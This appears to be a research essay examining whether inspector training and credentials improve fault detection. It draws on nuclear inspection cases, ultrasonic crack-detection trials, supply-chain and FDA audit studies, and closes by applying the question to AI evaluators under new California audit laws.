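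This matters most at Diablo Canyon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has 200 patches of damaged insulation and only two hide serious corrosion. If training makes an inspector question every patch, they will find both faults and raise 198 false alarms. If the pipe later leaks at one of the two corroded spots, an inquiry will probably focus on that patch and not on the 198 harmless ones. Training would be more useful if it taught inspectors to tell dangerous patches from harmless ones, but nobody has published evidence of how well it could do that at Diablo Canyon.

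But hindsight doesn't explain every criticism, because some rely on standards or warnings that existed at the time. The NRC recommended more direct observation at NIST long before the fuel melted, and the audit committee complained of complacency in 2019. At Davis-Besse, the air coolers had seldom needed cleaning, then needed it 28 times in about two and a half years, which was odd regardless of what happened later.

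Investigators could test the remaining judgements by mixing the NIST logs with ordinary logs from other reactors and giving them to inspectors who hadn't heard about the accident. If most inspectors flagged the latch problems within four hours, the original reviewers did poorly, but if few did, the task was harder than it looks now. Giving the same logs to people with and without the relevant training would also show whether training made a difference.

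### Why missed problems cannot give a failure rate

Inquiries also begin with failures, so we can't use them to measure how often qualified inspectors succeed. When an inspector notices rust on a vessel head and the company repairs it, there is no accident and usually no special inquiry.

This can make qualified inspectors look bad even when they are much better than unqualified ones. If qualified inspectors examined 900 serious faults and recognised 90% of them, while unqualified inspectors examined 100 and recognised 50%, the qualified group would miss 90 faults and the unqualified group 50. If every miss led to an inquiry, 64% of the inquiries would involve qualified inspectors, although an unqualified inspector would be five times as likely to miss any given fault.

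The cases are also an unrepresentative sample of misses, because investigators learned of these faults when something leaked, melted or corroded badly enough to be discovered, or when somebody complained. The sample leaves out missed faults that never caused trouble, and we don't know what most of those are. Training could matter more for them than it did in these cases if they are mostly subtle technical errors, and less if they are mostly things that nobody looked at.

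### How far the cases support each view

One well-documented miss can still show that a particular weakness exists.

| Case | Main step that failed | View it best supports | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Recognising | Inspectors need training in the specific area | Moderate |
| NIST | Examining, and to some extent pursuing | Time, scope and willingness to act matter more | Fairly strong |
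| Diablo Canyon | Examining or recognising, if detection was feasible at all | Time and scope matter more, with some role for specific training | Weak |

Davis-Besse supports training because inspectors had the evidence and one of them said he wouldn't have understood it. It also suggests that general experience isn't enough, since the resident inspectors knew the plant and still misread the signs. But it supports teaching inspectors about boric acid, not the qualification they may already have had. I'd call the evidence moderate at most, because the whole agency had stopped paying attention to the danger and FirstEnergy's records were misleading.

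At NIST, the inspectors had little time, read the logs quickly and never watched the crucial latch check. The agency's own staff gave much the same explanation. Another certificate would not have fixed any of these problems, though better training might have helped an inspector understand the latch check if one had been there to see it. The Aerotest case also gives some support to the view that training matters, but it involved at least two other mistakes.

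The Diablo Canyon case should change our opinion very little. The corrosion may have been practically impossible for an inspector to find, and the two sides disagree about what the inspection required. The NRC recommended more training, but agencies often do that after an incident whatever the cause, so the recommendation is weak evidence that a lack of training mattered.

None of the investigators reported that any of these inspectors had passed a test with hidden defects. The cases are therefore compatible with the view that a qualification counts only if inspectors have to find defects to earn it, but they don't test that view.

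## Trials with known defects: do certified examiners find more?

Researchers have directly measured detection rates for one group of nuclear inspectors, the ultrasonic examiners who look for cracks in welds. They gave the examiners pipes with known cracks and counted how many the examiners found.

These examiners work for plant owners and their contractors, not for the regulator, and their task is narrower than an NRC inspector's. A laboratory can cut open a pipe to check whether it has a crack, but there is no equivalent test for a maintenance programme. An NRC inspector also has to choose what to look at and decide whether to press a concern, which the trials don't test. The trials are good evidence about how certificates relate to recognising a fault, but weak evidence about the rest of inspection.

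### Detection rates and false calls

An examiner moves a probe along the outside of a pipe. The probe sends pulses of sound into the metal, and the examiner has to tell the echoes of cracks from those of harmless features.

A trial from 1981 shows how misleading a count of detections can be without the false calls (cracks reported in sound metal). Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a research laboratory working for the NRC, ran a round robin, in which every team examines the same specimens. Heasler and Doctor (1996), in *Piping Inspection Round Robin*, reported these results for cast stainless steel, a material with coarse grains that scatter sound:

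| Position of the probe | Largest cracks detected | Blank sections called cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Same side of the weld as the crack | 3 of 31 (10%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Opposite side of the weld | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 71 (13%) |

Teams detected more cracks from the opposite side, where the sound has to pass through the weld and the task should be harder, but their false-call rate also tripled. They were most likely calling more cracks everywhere, and a few of those calls happened to be right. Heasler and Doctor described performance in this material as little better than guessing.

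### Examiners with ordinary certificates in 1981

The trial had seven teams, each from a different company, which together carried out most of the inspections at US nuclear plants. Each team had three examiners, one at each of the industry's certification levels. The Level III examiners averaged about ten years' experience with ultrasound, the Level IIs about seven, and the Level Is about one. Heasler and Doctor considered the teams average or better, though not the best available.

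To prevent guessing, laboratory staff presented the specimens in random order and masked them so that they looked alike. Even the observer in the room didn't know which ones had cracks. Each team did about 250 examinations over three weeks, working eleven hours a day, with 30 minutes for each specimen.

Analysts from the same laboratory later compared this trial with two others in the NRC's *A Comparison of Three Round Robin Studies on ISI Reliability* (2003; ISI is in-service inspection). They used only the results for wrought stainless steel, which is easier to inspect than cast steel, with the probe on the same side as the crack. Six of the teams had examined this material. Averaged over the cracks, the best team's detection rate was 56%, the worst team's was 13%, and the other four teams' rates were between 42% and 53%.

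Half of these cracks were less than 2.5 mm deep, in a pipe wall about 14 mm thick, so a score of 50% is less alarming than it sounds. The gap between the teams is harder to excuse, since they all had the same mix of certificates and saw nearly the same cracks. However, the worst team at finding cracks was also the best at measuring them. The analysts suggested that it may have reported only the obvious ones, which are also easier to measure. If so, it probably made fewer false calls than the others, and its low score reflected caution more than a lack of skill.

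The trial also tested working conditions by having examiners, in some examinations, wear radiation clothing and reach a weld in an awkward position. These conditions made no significant difference to detection. The size of the crack and the type of metal, which certification can't change, mattered far more.

### Examiners who had passed a detection test

Stress corrosion cracks form when metal is under stress in a corrosive environment. In 1982 the NRC began to require a demonstration that the people, equipment and procedures used to inspect wrought stainless steel pipes for these cracks could detect them. EPRI ran the test and offered training. In 1985 Pacific Northwest Laboratory held a smaller round robin to see whether examiners had improved.

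Nine teams took part, and all but one had passed the detection test. This time the examiners worked alone when looking for cracks. In the data the NRC published, 14 examiners each looked for up to 13 cracks. They found about two-thirds on average, but individual scores ranged from 4 out of 11 to 13 out of 13. Two examiners missed the longest crack, which ran 131 mm along the weld.

Some of this spread is luck, because the test had only 13 cracks. But if everybody had had the same two-thirds chance of finding each crack, only about one examiner in thirty would have scored as low as the bottom three. Two of those three may have come from the team that hadn't passed the detection test, since teams usually supplied two examiners. Even then, at least one examiner who had recently passed a detection test found only 5 of the 13 cracks.

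Eleven of the 13 cracks had also been in the 1981 trial, so the results can be compared fairly directly. On average, the 1981 teams found 50% of those cracks and the 1985 examiners found 65%. The gain is encouraging, but examiners varied so much that the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to a gain of about 35 percentage points. Excluding the weakest 1981 team raises the 1981 average to 58% and removes about half of the gain.

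The comparison may also understate the improvement, because three-person teams did the work in 1981 and lone examiners did it in 1985. Or it may overstate the improvement, because it leaves out false calls, which the researchers had not measured in the same way across the three trials. One 1985 examiner recorded a length of 211 mm, roughly the whole section of weld under examination, for two cracks that were 23 mm and 28 mm long. The examiner got credit for finding both, but a plant would have learned very little about where they were.

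### Training helped examiners measure cracks

The clearest improvement between 1981 and 1985 was in measuring crack depth, which helps a plant decide whether a cracked pipe can stay in service. With perfect measurement, the estimated depth would rise by 1 mm for every extra millimetre of true depth. In 1981 it rose by only 0.07 mm, so the estimates barely depended on true depth. In 1985, after most teams had taken EPRI's depth test, it rose by 0.87 mm.

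This is good evidence that the examiners had learned something, but the 1985 trial made them look more skilled than they were. They had passed the test shortly before, and the trial used much the same format. Researchers showed them a small area that always contained a crack and asked how deep it was, whereas in a plant an examiner has to find the crack first.

In a later trial where examiners had to do both, their estimates rose by only 0.28 mm for each millimetre of true depth. Different people took part, so this doesn't show that anyone had forgotten their training. But it suggests that a good score soon after a course, on a test that resembles the course, can be a poor guide to ordinary work.

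### The international trial

The later trial was part of the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC), a European-led project that ran for 15 years. In 1989 and 1990, 23 teams from the United States, Japan and western Europe examined six pipe assemblies. The NRC comparison uses 26 flaws from these assemblies, including some artificial notches, though not every team examined every flaw. The comparison doesn't say which certificates the teams held, so the trial can show how much professional teams vary but not how much of that variation is due to certification.

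Detection rates varied a lot between teams. One team found all 26 flaws, while another found 8 of the 18 it examined. The analysts noticed that the teams fell into two groups. The 13 teams in the upper group found 85% of the flaws they examined, and the ten in the lower group found 51%.

The best explanation the analysts found was the recording threshold, which is how strong an echo must be before an examiner writes it down. Ten of the upper 13 teams recorded anything that stood out from the background noise. Seven of the lower ten ignored echoes below 20% of a reference level, or used an even higher cut-off. A manager could change that rule quickly without retraining anyone. But a lower threshold probably also produces more false calls, and the comparison excludes those, so the upper group may not have been better at telling cracks from harmless echoes.

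Some teams also didn't scan the edges of the counterbore, a machined area inside the pipe, because it was wider than usual and its edges were far from the weld. Some of the flaws were at those edges, so in the four-factor model, these teams failed to examine them.

The choice of flaws also affects the scores. To illustrate its method, the NRC comparison lists results for ten of the teams on 15 flaws, of which the teams found between 21% and 47%. Seven of those flaws, which none of the ten teams found, are missing from the final data. The analysts said they had left out flaws that ran across the weld, but there were only three of these. Without the seven, the score of the best of the ten teams rises from 7 out of 15 to 7 out of 8. There may be a good reason for the other exclusions, but the 85% and 51% figures are probably best read as scores on flaws that somebody had a reasonable chance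 of finding.

### Did detection improve over the decade?

The analysts fitted curves to the results of all three trials, so that the teams could be compared on cracks of equal depth:

| | 1981 | 1985 | 1989–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average depth of flaws | 2.3 mm | 2.7 mm | 4.4 mm |
| Estimated detection at 2 mm | 35% | 66% | 64% |
| Estimated detection at 5 mm | 67% | 82% | 87% |
| Estimated detection at 10 mm | 95% | 95% | 98% |
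| Working arrangements | Teams, 30 minutes per specimen | Lone examiners, limited time | Teams, specimens on loan for several weeks |

The NRC analysts concluded that detection had clearly improved. They may be right, since the detection estimates for small cracks rose a good deal. But when they combined the two later trials, they warned that if two trials share no flaws, nobody can tell whether the teams were better or the flaws were easier to detect. The same problem affects the comparison between the 1981 and 1989–1990 trials. Adjusting for depth helps, but not enough, because detection rates for two cracks of the same depth could easily differ by as much as 60 percentage points.

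Even if the improvement is real, testing is only one possible cause. Equipment and procedures changed over the decade, and more teams used automated techniques. The teams in the last trial also had weeks with the specimens in their own facilities, while the 1981 teams had half an hour per specimen. The results could therefore reasonably be used to support the view that time matters more than qualification.

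The analysts said a definite answer would require some teams from one trial to examine flaws from another. The 1981 and 1985 trials come closest to this because they share 11 cracks, and the gain in that comparison was modest and uncertain.

### What performance demonstration can add

The rules for performance demonstrations are now in Appendix VIII of Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) engineering code. The three trials tested examiners before the appendix took effect across the industry, so they can't show whether it improved detection. They do show how demanding one of its criteria is.

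Candidates' depth measurements must have a root mean square error (a typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes) of less than 3.2 mm. In the 1989–1990 trial, the NRC analysts estimated this error at 2.7 mm for flaws 5 mm deep and 5.2 mm for flaws 10 mm deep. The corresponding figures in 1985 were 4.1 mm and 5.2 mm. Heasler and Doctor said that none of the 1981 teams would have met the requirement. The NRC analysts expected only the best performers to pass unless skills, equipment or procedures improved a lot.

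A test may raise the average detection rate by excluding weaker teams, without improving anyone's skill. In the international trial, the average was 72%. If a test had admitted only the best 13 of the 23 teams, the average would have been 85%. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because some of the 13 were probably lucky and would do worse next time. If those 13 teams examined fewer welds than all 23 would have, the industry could find fewer cracks overall.

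The analysts' three categories of people, equipment and procedures also matter when deciding what a pass means. *Improvement of Effectiveness of In-Service Inspection in Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, covers the qualification of each separately and includes requalification for people. Separate qualification makes sense because an examiner who passes using a procedure with a low recording threshold may do much worse using one with a higher threshold, even though the certificate would be the same.

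### How long a test needs to be

A test of an examiner's skill can use the fewest cracks if it requires a perfect score. Suppose a regulator wants to be confident that an examiner finds more than 90% of cracks. An examiner whose true rate is exactly 90% has a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding every crack in a test of *n* cracks, and that chance first falls below 5% when *n* is 29. A perfect score on 29 cracks is therefore good evidence of a rate above 90%.

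However, an examiner who finds 95% of cracks would find all 29 only about 23% of the time, so a regulator that used this test would reject most candidates this good on their first attempt. Allowing one miss makes the test easier to pass, but it then needs 46 cracks to give the same assurance.

A more modest aim is to separate strong candidates, who find 90% of cracks, from weak ones, who find 70%:

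| Cracks in the test | Needed to pass | Weak candidates who pass | Strong candidates who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% | 26% |
| 30 | 26 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 50 | 1% | 3% |

A test with ten cracks often passes weak inspectors and fails good ones. With 30, a pass is fairly reliable, but a fail is less so. With 60, both kinds of mistake are rare.

A candidate who passes is more likely to be strong if few candidates are weak. If half the candidates are weak, about 17% of those who pass the ten-crack test will be weak. If only one in ten is weak, the figure falls to about 2%. This is a good argument for requiring training and experience before a short test, as the industry does.

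Taken alone, the 1985 examiner's score of 13 cracks out of 13 would be strong evidence against a true detection rate below about 79%, but the rate could still be anywhere between 79% and 100%. The score was also the best of 14, and the best score in a group is usually partly luck.

The test also needs blank specimens. A candidate who makes no false calls on ten blanks could still have a false-call rate as high as 26%, by the same 5% standard. These calculations also treat all cracks as equally hard to find, which the trials show is wrong. Testing a candidate on sixty similar cracks in material that is easy to inspect would give a precise estimate of how well they find that sort of crack, but not of how well they find cracks in cast stainless steel.

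### Do two examiners find more than one?

A plant could send two examiners if certification can't guarantee that one will find a crack. In the international trial, a typical team found about 73% of flaws, counting each flaw equally. Two teams would together find about 93% if they missed flaws independently. The NRC data imply that a random pair would find about 87%, because teams tended to miss the same flaws. For example, 22 of the 23 teams missed a crack that was 2 mm deep and only about 1 mm long.

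The same thing happens when people look for errors in documents. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (*Energies*, 2025), by researchers at Tsinghua University, describes an earlier experiment by Kantorowitz in which one team of three inspectors found 35% of the defects in a software specification. Nine such teams would have found 98% between them if their results had been independent, but they found 78%. The Tsinghua researchers blamed the shortfall on similar training and a shared inspection method, and ran an experiment to see whether more varied teams would do better.

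The participants were 23 undergraduates at Ohio State University, mostly in computer science and electrical engineering, and none was a professional inspector. Over three days, they learned two ways of checking a software specification against what users had asked for. One was a checklist of questions. In the other, students built a model of the software, and a computer tool ran it through different scenarios to expose errors.

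The defects had arisen naturally, so nobody knew exactly how many there were. The researchers estimated the total from how much different inspectors' lists overlapped. The less two inspectors' lists overlap, the more defects both have probably missed.

The students worked alone, and the researchers then combined their lists into imaginary teams. Pairs with different majors did no better than pairs with the same major, whether the specification was short or long, but teams that mixed the two methods did better than teams that used only one.

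The result for majors is weaker than it looks, because the study could have missed a moderate benefit from mixing majors. The researchers created 25 pairs from 11 computer science students by using each student in several pairs, which gave them much less information than 25 separate pairs would. Scores also varied widely, and many of the comparisons had little statistical power.

The researchers' explanation is plausible, though. All the students had taken the same short course, read the same documents and used the same methods, which probably mattered more than what they had studied before. If the same is true of nuclear inspectors, two people from different backgrounds may miss much the same defects after going through the same qualification programme. A plant or regulator that wants a second check might gain more from an inspector who works in a different way than from one with a different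 background.

Practice on similar documents seems to have helped the students in this experiment, at least at first. They missed fewer defects with each of their first three practice rounds, then stopped improving. But there was no untrained group for comparison, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the software and the forms.

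## Studies of training and credentials in other kinds of inspection

In the ultrasonic trials the researchers knew where the cracks were, but few examiners took part. Studies of factory auditors and drug-plant investigators each cover more than ten thousand inspections, enough to reveal effects of a few per cent. However, nobody knows how many faults the sites contained, so the researchers had to rely on what inspectors reported. The samples still help to separate the effects of formal credentials, later training and experience, which tend to go together in an inspector's career.

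### Auditors of supplier factories

Companies that sell clothes, toys and electronics hire auditing firms to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Auditors checked each factory against a common list of items, including child labour, minimum wages and blocked exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

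The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, because simply comparing trained auditors with untrained ones would be misleading if the firm sent its best people to the worst factories. They also adjusted for the year, team size, how many times the firm had audited the factory, and several other things.

| Difference between teams or audits | Change in violations recorded | 95% confidence interval |
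|---|---|---|
| One more in-house skills course | +2% | +1% to +4% |
| Whole team trained for a certification scheme, compared with none | −2% | −6% to +2% |
| At least one member with a graduate degree | +3% | −2% to +8% |
| At least one member who had audited the factory before | −4% | −8% to −0.4% |
| All women, compared with all men | +6% | +2% to +9% |
| Women and men, compared with all men | +7% | +3% to +11% |
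| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | −8% | −13% to −3% |

The in-house courses taught skills such as interpreting national labour laws and detecting doctored payrolls. The researchers counted the courses taken by each team's best-trained member, and the average was just over two. They estimated that a team with that much training would record about 5% more violations than a team with none. Even if better recognition explained the whole difference, the effect would be like raising the chance of recognising a fault from 50% to only about 52%.

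The estimate is also less certain than it appears in the table. The effect of a course falls to 1.3% when only audits by two or more people are included, and to 1.2% when each factory's first audit is excluded. Both figures are statistically compatible with zero and with the original 2%. A smaller effect in larger teams isn't surprising, because one member's training is a weaker guide to the whole team's ability.

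Formal credentials did no better. Certification training covers the rules of a particular scheme, such as the SA8000 standard for working conditions, and the interval in the table makes a large benefit unlikely. The in-house courses don't seem to have hidden such a benefit, although auditors with one kind of training tended to have the other. When the researchers left in-house courses and length of service out of the model, the estimate for certification training rose only to about +2%, still indistinguishable from zero.

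This result does not settle whether qualification helps inspectors catch more, for two reasons. First, certification training may direct auditors towards violations that the researchers excluded from the count, such as restrictions on workers' right to organise. Second, the credential most like an NRC qualification was the firm's own lead auditor status, and every team needed at least one person who qualified for it, so there were no teams without a lead auditor for comparison.

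Experience helped for a few years and then stopped adding much. The model predicts 6.1 violations when a team's longest-serving member has been with the firm for two years, and 6.7 when that member has been there for six. A seventh year makes no difference. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn tricks, such as how to tell that a factory uses child labour when the children aren't there on the day of the audit.

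### Better detection or stricter reporting?

Short and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how training and experience affect auditors' decisions. Training might teach auditors to see more violations, or it might make them feel more obliged to report the ones they see. In an earlier summary of the work, *Monitoring the Monitors*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2014) described audits by experienced and highly trained auditors as the most stringent, which fits either explanation.

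The yes-or-no list helps a little because an auditor can't raise the count by splitting one blocked exit into three findings, as NRC regions could with related issues. But the auditor still has to decide whether a half-blocked exit counts as blocked.

Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, a difference four times as large as the 2% gain from a training course. Who pays can't change what auditors know, but it could change how hard they look or what they are willing to write down. The gain from a course could easily come from greater effort or willingness to record violations too, rather than from greater knowledge.

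Inspectors don't need training to recognise some violations, such as a locked exit. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met the SA8000 standard. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. Either the auditors didn't check the exits, or they found them locked and certified the factory anyway, or somebody locked the exits after the audit.

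Experience may help inspectors find more violations but make them report a smaller share. New inspectors sometimes cite everything because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are risky, while experienced ones let more pass. The flat part of the experience curve could therefore mean that auditors stop improving after six years, or that they keep finding more violations but cite a smaller share of them.

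The researchers deal more convincingly with how auditors were assigned. The firm told them that it chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a lead auditor, and their data fit this account. Teams' training varied almost as much between audits of the same factory as between factories, so the firm was not routinely sending its best-trained people to particular places. It might still have sent them when it had new reasons to suspect problems at a factory.

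As a further check, the researchers used the average training at the local office in place of the team's own. This check is fairly weak because the office averages changed little over time, so comparing each factory with itself removes most of the variation the check depends on.

### Drug-plant investigators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer match to the NRC because its investigators work for a government regulator and inspect complicated technical processes. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, an early draft of a study they later published, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson examined 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. They asked what made an inspection more likely to end in the FDA's most severe classification, which means the agency will recommend sanctions.

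The study examined five courses that the FDA considered important. The estimates below come from a probit model, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no outcomes. A positive coefficient means a severe outcome was more likely after the investigator had taken the course. The last column gives the largest change in probability that each coefficient could produce.

| Course | Inspections by someone who had taken it | Coefficient (95% confidence interval) | Largest possible change in probability |
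|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drug school | 26% | −0.02 (−0.18 to 0.13) | 1 percentage point |
| Advanced drug school | 6% | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.27) | 2 points |
| Pre-approval inspections | 3% | −0.36 (−0.63 to −0.08) | 14 points |
| Active ingredient manufacturing | 6% | −0.34 (−0.53 to −0.16) | 14 points |
| Industrial sterilisation | 11% | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.39) | 9 points |

The general courses made no detectable difference. Two specialist courses went with fewer severe outcomes and one with more. The number of other courses an investigator had taken had almost no effect, and that estimate is fairly precise. (The draft describes the three specialist effects as 22, 33 and 26 percentage points, but its own coefficients can't produce changes that large. The figures may be relative changes.)

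The sterilisation result fits the view that inspectors need specific knowledge, since someone who has learned how sterilisation fails is more likely to notice when a plant is doing it badly. But the course on active ingredients was equally specific, and it was associated with fewer severe outcomes. Perhaps it taught investigators which odd-looking practices are acceptable, so they raised fewer false alarms. If so, they were doing a better job but would look worse in a study that counted only severe outcomes.

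Timing could also explain some of this. The model adjusts for differences between the most active investigators, so for them it largely compares inspections before and after a course. This is a good way to separate the effect of a course from the kind of person who takes it. But the draft lists no adjustment for calendar year. If severe outcomes became rarer over the period for some other reason, courses that investigators mostly took late in the period would seem to reduce them.

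The results for experience are also hard to interpret. Investigators who had done more inspections in the past 12 months were more likely to reach a severe outcome, while those who had done more in the 12 months before that were less likely to. The researchers suggest that investigators forget what they learned, but forgetting would only explain why older inspections had no effect, not a negative one. For an investigator who does the same number of inspections every year, the two effects roughly cancel out.

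In *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (2011), Macher, Mayo and Nickerson concluded that investigators differ considerably and that the differences depend partly on training and experience. Short and colleagues cite it as evidence that more experienced government inspectors are less stringent, the reverse of their own finding about private auditors.

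The clearest result in the draft is that investigators differ a lot, even after adjusting for the plant, the product and their training. About 18% of the investigators whom the researchers could assess individually differed significantly from the average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The FDA tries to assign investigators at random, or at least to vary them, so that they don't grow too close to a company. This makes it less likely that the differences merely reflect who gets the bad plants. But we still can't tell whether the tough investigators notice more problems or are less willing to let them pass.

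A recent change at the FDA might provide a better test of specialist training. McCarty (2025) reports in *FDA's use of generalist field investigators creating new dilemmas* that the agency has switched to generalists for its field inspections. If some offices switched earlier than others, a researcher could compare what investigators found in the two groups of offices before and after the change. The comparison would be stronger if it also covered later recalls, which depend less on what investigators chose to record.

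Training can also affect inspection by keeping people in the job. The GAO reported that insufficient training was among the reasons FDA drug investigators left, along with travel, pay and workload, and that the loss of experienced staff was already making it harder for the agency to meet its inspection goals. A course could therefore increase the number of faults caught if it persuaded investigators to stay, even if it didn't make them better at finding faults.

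### Inspectors who know the site well

Studies of repeat visits suggest that inspectors who know a site well may record fewer violations there, even though familiarity should help them notice changes. In the factory audits, teams with a returning member recorded 4% fewer.

The effect was larger in Florida's restaurants. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) used inspections from 2003 to 2010 and found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a returning inspector on a second visit. The gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited more often. Jin and Lee attribute part of the gap to differences in inspectors' strictness and part to newcomers' fresh eyes.

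Inspectors may record fewer violations on repeat visits because they stop noting trivial ones. Product recalls are one way to check, because they result from faults discovered later. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, a trade-press account of a study of medical device makers, reports that the risk of a recall rose 57% after the same FDA investigator's third audit of a firm. This suggests that repeat investigators were missing important faults. It could also mean that the FDA kept sending the same investigator back to firms with persistent problems.

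If newcomers report 17.5% more for reasons unrelated to training, that would explain about one of the six violations that visiting inspectors found in Region II. The factory audits also give a rough idea of how much more first inspections find. Auditors recorded an average of 9.1 violations at a factory's first audit in the sample and 6.6 at the second, or 38% more the first time. Applying both increases to Region II would explain about two of the six violations. Factories and restaurants are poor comparisons for cask loading, and a permanent resident knows a site better than any restaurant inspector does, so these effects could explain a considerably larger share of the violations.

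Bank supervision shows how a regulator could separate the effect of the inspector from the effect of the site. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks at intervals fixed by law. In *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation*, Seru found that federal supervisors downgraded a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Neither group chose its banks, and both applied the same rules, so the difference must come from the supervisors and the agencies they work for. Seru attributes it to the agencies' design and incentives.

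The NRC could use the same arrangement for spent fuel. A fully qualified specialist and a resident from another plant with the partial qualification could take turns inspecting loading campaigns at the same site. Both would be visitors, and over several campaigns they would face much the same equipment and staff. The NRC would have to fix the schedule in advance, or managers might send the specialist whenever they expected trouble.

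### Re-inspection as a measure of missed problems

None of these comparisons gives a detection rate. A regulator can estimate one by sending a second inspector to the same site soon after the first, without sharing the first inspector's findings.

Suppose the first inspector finds six faults and the second finds eight, four of which the first also found. The first inspector found half of the faults that the second found, so a reasonable estimate is that the first detects 50% of all faults and that there are 12 in total. The Tsinghua researchers used the same reasoning to estimate how many defects their students had missed.

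The estimated detection rate will be too high if both inspectors tend to miss the same things, as people with the same training may. If the site has ten more faults that neither of them could recognise, the total is 22 and the first inspector's real detection rate is 27%. When comparing qualified and unqualified inspectors, it helps to have the same team re-inspect after both groups. But if the re-inspectors are qualified, they may share more blind spots with the qualified group, which would make that group look better than it is.

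The site also has to stay the same between visits. If the company repairs a fault after the first inspection, the second inspector can't find it, and a new fault will look like one the first inspector missed. Ordinary follow-up visits are therefore a poor way to compare inspectors. In the factory data, auditors recorded about 29% fewer violations on re-audits, but re-audits mostly return to areas where auditors found problems before, and the factory has had time to fix them.

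Re-inspection can also help separate detection from strictness if both inspectors keep notes on everything they noticed, including what they decided not to report. If the first inspector noted a fault that only the second reported, the first recognised it and chose not to report it. If the first inspector didn't note it, they probably never saw it or didn't realise it was a fault.

The main obstacle is the number of re-inspections needed. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% detection rate from a 50% one, the re-inspectors would need to find nearly 400 faults after each group of inspectors. That would take about 60 factory re-audits per group at 6.5 violations per visit, or about 340 re-inspections per group at the rate of Region II's storage inspections, which averaged about 1.1 violations and minor items each.

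### What carries over to nuclear plants

The biggest difference is that serious faults are rare. Collecting 400 serious NRC findings for each group would take about 2,000 reactor-years, or roughly two decades across all American reactors. Re-inspection would therefore have to rely on minor faults, but an inspector who is good at spotting missing paperwork may not be good at recognising the first signs of corrosion in a vessel head.

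Even counting minor faults, the NRC recorded only about 12,000 findings in 13 years, while the factory auditors recorded about 109,000 violations in six. With about a ninth as many records, and everything else equal, the standard error of an estimate would be three times as large. A 2% effect like that of the factory auditors' courses would then be only as large as its standard error, too small to distinguish from zero even with every NRC finding from that period. The absence of a visible effect in the NRC's records therefore wouldn't be evidence that training has no effect.

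The evidence on familiarity carries over better to nuclear inspection, at least in direction. NRC residents spend far more time at one site than any of the inspectors in these studies, which gives them more chances to stop noticing things. But it also lets them watch a leak rate creep up over months, as the residents at Davis-Besse did, which someone who visits once a year can't do. A resident trained to interpret such changes could be better than a visitor who is new to the site, but these studies can't show by how much, because none of them includes inspectors who are on site almost every day.

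Nuclear plants also report many of their own problems. Factory auditors have to find violations that managers may be hiding, so it makes sense that a course on doctored payrolls would help them. An NRC inspector more often has to work out which of hundreds of reports from plant staff matter. Owners sometimes leave misleading records, as FirstEnergy did, but for most inspections a course in recognising technical warning signs is probably more useful than one in detecting deception. The FDA's course on sterilisation looks the closest to such a technical course among those in these studies.

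Finally, the studies measure the effect of a bit more training on people who already had some. On the average factory team, the best-trained member had taken two courses, while a reactor inspector trains for up to two years before qualifying. An extra course could easily help the reactor inspector less, because he or she has already learned the most useful things. It could also help more if it covers something the existing programme leaves out, as the Diablo Canyon inspectors' training left out corrosion under insulation.

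## Would credentials improve what AI evaluators catch?

AI evaluators are easier to test than nuclear inspectors in one way. A researcher can plant a fault (a dangerous capability or behaviour that the evaluator ought to find) in a language model and give every evaluator an exact copy, which nobody can do with a power plant. But evaluators' work is harder in two ways. The law lets NRC inspectors into a plant, while AI evaluators mostly see what a developer agrees to show them. And an inspector can compare a crane's lifting height with a figure in the design documents, but for many AI behaviours nobody has written down what a correct result looks like.

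### What the new laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. SB 813 has the state designate "independent verification organizations", or verifiers, with expertise in assessing AI risks. Nine days later Newsom brought the deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the state to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027 and open the registry by December 1, 2027.

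Auditors don't have to pass an examination to join the registry. According to the statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor supplies contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The state must display a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

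The law is stricter about independence. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, and nobody can negotiate for a job with the company while working on its audit. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The auditor must ensure that the people it assigns "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" for the job, but the state does not check this in advance. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards, which is a little like the NRC's credit for experience. The agency that runs the registry may adopt further competence standards, so it could probably add an examination without a new law.

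One clause, which comes close to addressing whether audits find faults, requires auditors to describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy, reliability or validity of their protocols. But the requirement doesn't apply if they make no such claims, and they can redact trade secrets from any description they do give.

The registry also covers less than its name suggests. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish would presumably count. A voluntary test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might not, although people usually mean that kind of work when they talk about AI evaluators.

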